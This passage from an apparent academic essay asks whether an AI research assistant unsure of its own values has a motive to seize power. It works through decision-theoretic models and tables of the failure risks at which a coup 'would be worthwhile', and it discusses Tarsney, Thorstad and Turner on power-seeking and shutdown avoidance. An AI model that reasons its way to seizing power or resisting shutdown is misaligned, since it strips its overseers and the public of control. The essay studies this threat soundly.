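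Simulation can still be useful. Pilots learn a great deal in flight simulators, which engineers can check against real aircraft. The assistant could likewise check its simulated raters against real ones, provided it still had real raters who would tell it the truth.

### What a seizure adds and what it removes

The need for experience gives premise 3 some independent support, because certain experiences require resources and freedom. To work out its values, the assistant might need to run a laboratory for several years, control a robot, or choose its own projects without asking anyone. If its developers refused, power would give it experience that it could not get by thinking longer.

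However, few of these experiences require control of the world. An agent could learn what running a laboratory is like by running just one, and developers might agree to that. Seizing power would also put some experiences out of reach, such as earning the trust of people who are free to withhold it. Seizing power might well be a transformative experience itself, so the agent can't be sure beforehand what ruling would do to its preferences. If Sobel and Rosati are right, ruling would already have changed the mind with which the agent had any later experiences.

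The effect on exchange is worse. If an agent kills nearly everyone, as the successor to Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, it loses almost everyone who doesn't share its starting points. A more careful ruler could keep people alive and free to disagree, and even reward its best critics.

This would preserve some kinds of criticism. If the ruler published a flawed proof, a mathematician would have little reason to keep quiet about the mistake, and anyone could tell the ruler about an idea it had never come across. Criticism of the ruler's conduct is harder to preserve. A rater who depends on the assistant for food and electricity may praise its work whatever she thinks of it. The assistant could let people write anonymously and promise not to punish anyone, but they would have good reason to doubt the promises of an agent that had just taken power from them.

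Anderson's work on abolition suggests that even honest criticism might not be enough. Slaveholders could hear the arguments against slavery, and many ignored them for as long as they had the power to. A ruler that lets everyone speak but can overrule everyone could ignore them too. Unlike a slaveholder, the agent wants to find out what it values. But once it had seized power, it would have a reason to prefer some answers, because others would require it to give the power back. It could guard against this bias by giving people a veto over some of its decisions, or control over part of its hardware. It would then be giving back some of the power it had seized to get criticism that was available before the seizure.

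## How much the answer changes the motive to seize power

Suppose the research assistant has worked out that seizing power would help it settle whether discovery or approval matters more. It could lose everything in a failed coup, so it still has to ask how much settling the question is worth. Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate that value.

### What finding out is worth

The *value of information* is how much an agent can expect to gain by learning something before it chooses. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximizes expected value. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

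The proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out in a few lines, compares two orders of doing the same sums. Let *g*(*k*, *j*) be the probability of learning result *k* times the value of act *j* if *k* is the result. An agent that chooses now adds up these numbers for each act and picks the act with the highest total. An agent that waits picks the best act for each result and then adds up. Waiting can't do worse:

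Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*).

The agent that waits can get at least as high a total as it would by choosing now, because it can pick the same act whatever it learns. It does better unless one act is best under every result.

Skyrms points out that Good's theorem has hidden assumptions. Getting the information must not change the situation or the available acts, and the agent must expect to respond sensibly to what it learns. In a film Skyrms recalls, Costello breaks the first condition when he has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. Seizing power also breaks the first condition, because the agent can't afterwards choose to have left everyone alone. So although Good's theorem gives the agent a reason to find out, it doesn't show that finding out is worth a coup.

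Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for an agent that makes no observations and only thinks, as long as the agent trusts its thinking. Trust here means that the agent's present probability for any claim equals the average of the probabilities it might end up with. An agent that expects someone to manipulate its reflection can't assume that the two are equal.

Good's proof uses one standard to judge outcomes throughout. This works if the assistant is uncertain about a fixed target, because it can treat whether discovery is the right goal as an unknown fact and score every outcome by whichever goal is right. But if the inquiry might replace the assistant's values, the theorem doesn't determine whether to judge the result by the old values or the new ones.

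In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar theorem for agents that think about their own values. Their agent examines an option more closely and finds that it covers two different ones. Suppose the assistant values its mathematics project at 0.6. It then distinguishes writing up the results for other people from leaving them in its notes, and values these at 0.8 and 0.4. It couldn't have known in advance which would be better, but it gains because it can now choose the one worth 0.8 instead of an option worth 0.6 on average.

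This theorem applies only if the agent's present valuation of an option equals the average of the valuations it might reach by reflecting. London and Mohseni also set aside transformative experiences, so their agent only becomes more precise about what it already endorses. The theorem therefore covers careful thinking, but not a period of absolute rule that might change the agent's preferences.

Some of London and Mohseni's other results give an agent reasons not to seize power. By thinking more closely, an agent may find that it doesn't have to settle a conflict between its own wants, for instance if the assistant finds a way of doing its mathematics that people would also thank it for. The same can happen between agents. In one example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange, until they realise that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. In the paper's bargaining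 model, two agents whose wants differ this much each get twice as much once they draw the distinction. An assistant that doesn't know exactly what it wants therefore has some reason to talk to its developers before fighting them, although the model assumes that both sides keep the bargain.

London and Mohseni also work out when an agent should stop reflecting. If each step gains less than the one before, the agent should continue until the next step would lose more than it gains. Suppose successive steps would gain 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01, and each would also lose 0.015. The agent should take three steps. If gains shrink in this way, an agent would get the most valuable steps from its permitted resources, and seizing power would add the less valuable ones at a much greater loss. This would not hold if a conceptual breakthrough came late.

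An agent with unsettled values may also be unable to say whether discovery is 60% or 30% likely to be the right goal. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. According to *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), an agent that judges each plan by its worst expected value across the probabilities it allows can lose by learning only if it has to act on the result. The assistant might be in that position if its copies had agreed in advance to be bound by whatever they found.

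### A model of the choice

The following model puts seizing power and its risks on the same scale. All its numbers are invented, and it only illustrates how the parts of the decision fit together.

The assistant thinks discovery is 60% likely to be the right goal and approval 40%. It scores 1 for serving the right goal and 0 for serving the wrong one. Its permitted resources have a 50% chance of revealing which goal is right. If they don't, it serves discovery and is right 60% of the time. Staying put is therefore worth

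0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

Suppose that compute, time and security are the limits on value clarification, and that a successful seizure would raise the chance of finding the answer to 95%. Success is then worth 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.98. If the seizure fails, the assistant loses everything and scores 0. With a probability *L* of failure, the attempt is worth (1 − *L*) × 0.98, which is more than 0.8 only if *L* is below 1 − 0.8/0.98, or about 18%.

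If the assistant mainly lacks conceptual insight, a seizure might raise the chance of finding the answer only to 55%. Success would then have an expected value of 0.82, and the attempt would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing everything were below about 2.4%. The acceptable risk varies by a factor of more than seven depending on what limits value clarification. But even a seizure certain to reveal the answer would justify a risk of only 20%, because the assistant could already expect 0.8 without one.

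So far, we have considered only how seized resources would help the assistant find out what it values. They might also help it act on those values, unless limited resources would fully satisfy its goal. If the value it gets from resources grows in proportion to how much it has, ten times the resources make success worth ten times as much. The table gives the highest chance of losing everything at which a seizure would still be worthwhile.

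| A successful seizure multiplies the score by | Chance of finding the answer stays at 50% | Rises to 55% | Rises to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (satiable goal) | 0% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 1.1 | 9% | 11% | 26% |
| 2 | 50% | 51% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 92% |

In the bottom row, the bottleneck barely matters. Even if power did nothing to help the assistant settle its values, it would accept a 90% risk of losing everything for a chance at ten times the means to act on them. The bottleneck therefore determines how strong the motive to clarify values is, but it determines the strength of the whole motive to seize power mainly for agents whose goals are satiable.

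The figures in the bottom row depend on the assistant having no other way to get more resources. If its developers would eventually let it use five times as many resources, waiting would be worth 4, and the thresholds would fall from 90% and 92% to 51% and 59%. The bottom-row figures also depend on the assistant caring only about the average result. Many people would refuse a gamble with a 90% chance of ruin even if the prize were large enough to make up for it on average.

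The top row assumes that the assistant can serve only one of its two goals, for example because serving one spoils the other. If it could serve both, and both were satiable, it might satisfy them without finding out which was right. That could take only about twice its permitted resources, a much smaller request than control of a datacenter.

### Not knowing whether the goal is satiable

An agent that is unsure of its goal may not know which row of the table it is in. Suppose finishing one branch of mathematics would fully achieve the discovery goal, whereas approval would always be worth more if more people gave it. Seizing power would multiply the score for approval by ten and leave the score for discovery unchanged. Even if the chance of finding the answer stayed at 50%, the assistant would accept a risk of up to 81%, because it would gain so much if approval, the less likely goal, turned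 out to be right. If it still hadn't found the answer after the seizure, it would serve approval despite thinking that this is probably the wrong goal.

This result depends on how the assistant compares its goals. I set a score of 1 on each goal to what permitted resources could achieve. If a score of 1 is instead the most that seized resources could achieve, permitted resources still score 1 on discovery but only 0.1 on approval. The acceptable risk then falls from 81% to 22.5%, although the goals and resources are the same.

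*Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, discusses this kind of problem for moral theories and considers several ways of comparing how much is at stake according to each. The assistant would need such a comparison to tell whether seizing power was worth the risk. Choosing how to make the comparison is a conceptual problem, so an agent that lacked insight might not be able to work out whether it had a good reason to seize power.

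### Regret and distraction

The settled values might condemn the seizure itself. Let *c* be the chance of this, whichever of the two goals is right, and let *k* be how bad the result would then be on the same scale. If success would otherwise be worth *V*, it is now worth

(1 − *c*)*V* − *ck*.

With a satiable goal, a 95% chance of finding the answer and a 10% chance of condemnation, this comes to 0.882 − 0.1*k*. Even a seizure certain to succeed wouldn't be worthwhile if *k* was more than 0.82. A one-in-ten chance of regret is therefore enough to rule out the seizure if what the agent regrets is about as bad as achieving its goal is good.

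With a proportional goal and ten times the resources, *k* would have to be more than about 80 for the agent to reject a seizure that was certain to succeed. That is high, but *k* might be that large if the seizure killed billions of people and the agent turned out to care about them. The value of *k* also depends on what the agent could undo. It could return a datacenter, but it couldn't revive people it had killed. Before attempting a seizure, the assistant can investigate whether it might condemn one, so this may be the most valuable question to use its permitted resources on.

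Holding power would also divert some of the assistant's attention from reflection. Suppose that defending its position halved the improvement it had hoped for, so the chance of finding the answer rose only from 50% to 72.5%. With a satiable goal and no chance of condemnation, success would then be worth 0.89, and the acceptable risk would fall from 18% to about 10%. If defence left less time for reflection than the assistant had before the seizure, it would be less likely to find the answer than if it had not seized power.

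Adding a 10% chance of condemnation, with *k* set at 0, reduces the value of success to 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.801. The assistant would then accept a risk of only about 0.1%. With a proportional goal and ten times the resources, it would still accept a 90% risk. An agent with many copies could have some guard the others while they reflected, which would reduce the attention lost but not the chance of regret.

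### When power is a predictable aim

The model describes one imaginary agent whose possible goals we know, whereas the general debate about power-seeking concerns how much we can predict about an agent without knowing its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of *lotteries* an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. To represent our ignorance of an agent's goals, he imagines that they are randomly generated. The random process doesn't favour any outcome over another or rule out any set of preferences, though the agent it produces almost certainly cares about something.

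Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, such an agent is more likely to choose the first, though not certain to. If the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept a small enough risk to reach it. He treats free information as a form of power, because an agent that can ignore what it learns never loses an option by learning it.

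Goal uncertainty strengthens the result about adding lotteries if the agent expects to learn its goal before it has to use them. An agent that already knows its goal may have no use for the extra lotteries, whereas one that is still uncertain has a reason to want them because they might help with whatever goal it turns out to have. Tarsney doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his proof.

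The effect is quite different for an agent that expects never to learn its goal. If it were as ignorant as Tarsney's outside observer, every outcome would look equally good to it on average, and power would be worthless to it. Whether that agent had a motive to seize power would depend entirely on the bottleneck. The research assistant is less ignorant, since it has only two candidate goals and knows what would count as more of each.

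Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely just add options. Pursuing power usually closes some off, such as a quiet private life. In those cases, an agent's uncertainty about its goal weakens its motive to seize power, because it may turn out to want what it gave up.

He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what these random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, with the rest at about 8% each. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it can rule that outcome out and be sure of getting something it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where it can give that outcome a 25% chance instead of 11%. So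 we can't predict which position an agent would choose without knowing how many of the outcomes it likes, and an agent that is uncertain about its goals may not be able to predict its own choice.

Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may not help much with prediction. He thinks it is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most such agents will be tempted to seek that power unless they can expect very good results without it or seeking it has very large drawbacks. The claim may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world with many other powerful actors.

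Uncertainty about its goals makes near-absolute power more attractive to an agent in one respect, because such power would serve almost any goal the agent might turn out to have. This reasoning doesn't cover goals about how the agent got its power. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their preferences won't change, so his results don't apply to an agent that expects ruling to change what it wants. And if the agent's likely goals are satiable, it can already expect good results without power, which is one of the conditions under which Tarsney expects an agent not to be tempted to seize it.

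### What the theorems leave unproved

Even if power would help with almost any goal, an agent might not pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore separates three claims:

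- *Goal Realization*: certain things would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence depends on the claim of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments he examines don't establish this claim, which is weaker than concluding that the claim is false.

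One of these arguments starts from the difficulty of giving AI systems the goals we intend. Thorstad replies that small errors in those goals aren't enough to motivate seizing power. An agent would have to care far too little about people losing power, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh their loss. He calls the latter *rapid swamping*. In the model above, a proportional goal can swamp other considerations because its value keeps growing as the agent seizes more resources, while a satiable goal is much less likely to because satisfying it can add only a limited amount of value.

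Thorstad also argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a badly specified goal at any cost. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm. A chat reply is weak evidence of what a model would do if it had a real chance to gain power, but it suggests that a language model with unsettled values may include concern for people among its possible goals. That would make it more likely to condemn seizing power.

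Thorstad then considers a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each with a reward. They show that, across the ways of swapping rewards between states, going where there are more options is the best choice at least as often as going where there are fewer. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so most ways of assigning the rewards favour avoiding it. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is very different from disempowering humanity. An agent could keep its options open to help people or save whales.

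He also doubts that this threat would be hard to remove. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Because Dreamland has so many options, the same theorem would imply that agents tend to go there. If we reply that a sensible agent wouldn't care which sheep it counted, we can no longer predict what it will do just by counting options.

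Giving an agent permitted compute, time and protection to work out its values could remove most of its wish to seize power for that purpose, but very little of its wish for more resources to act on those values. Suppose the developers gave the assistant enough of all three to raise its chance of finding the answer from 50% to 90%. Not seizing power would then be worth 0.96. With a satiable goal, the assistant would risk a seizure that raised the chance to 95% only if the probability of losing everything was below about 2%, instead of 18%. With a proportional goal, it would still accept a 90% chance of losing everything if the seizure brought ten times the resources.

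Thorstad's last objection is that agents act on their own values, not on swapped versions of them. He would help an old lady across the street, and the existence of many possible value systems on which he would rob her doesn't make him at all likely to do it. Goal uncertainty partly answers this objection, because an agent with unsettled values takes other possible values into account. But it considers only the values its training and experience have made plausible to it, and gives more weight to the more likely ones. The research assistant has to consider that it might value approval above discovery, but it has no reason to give equal weight to the possibility that it values robbery, however many such value systems we could list.
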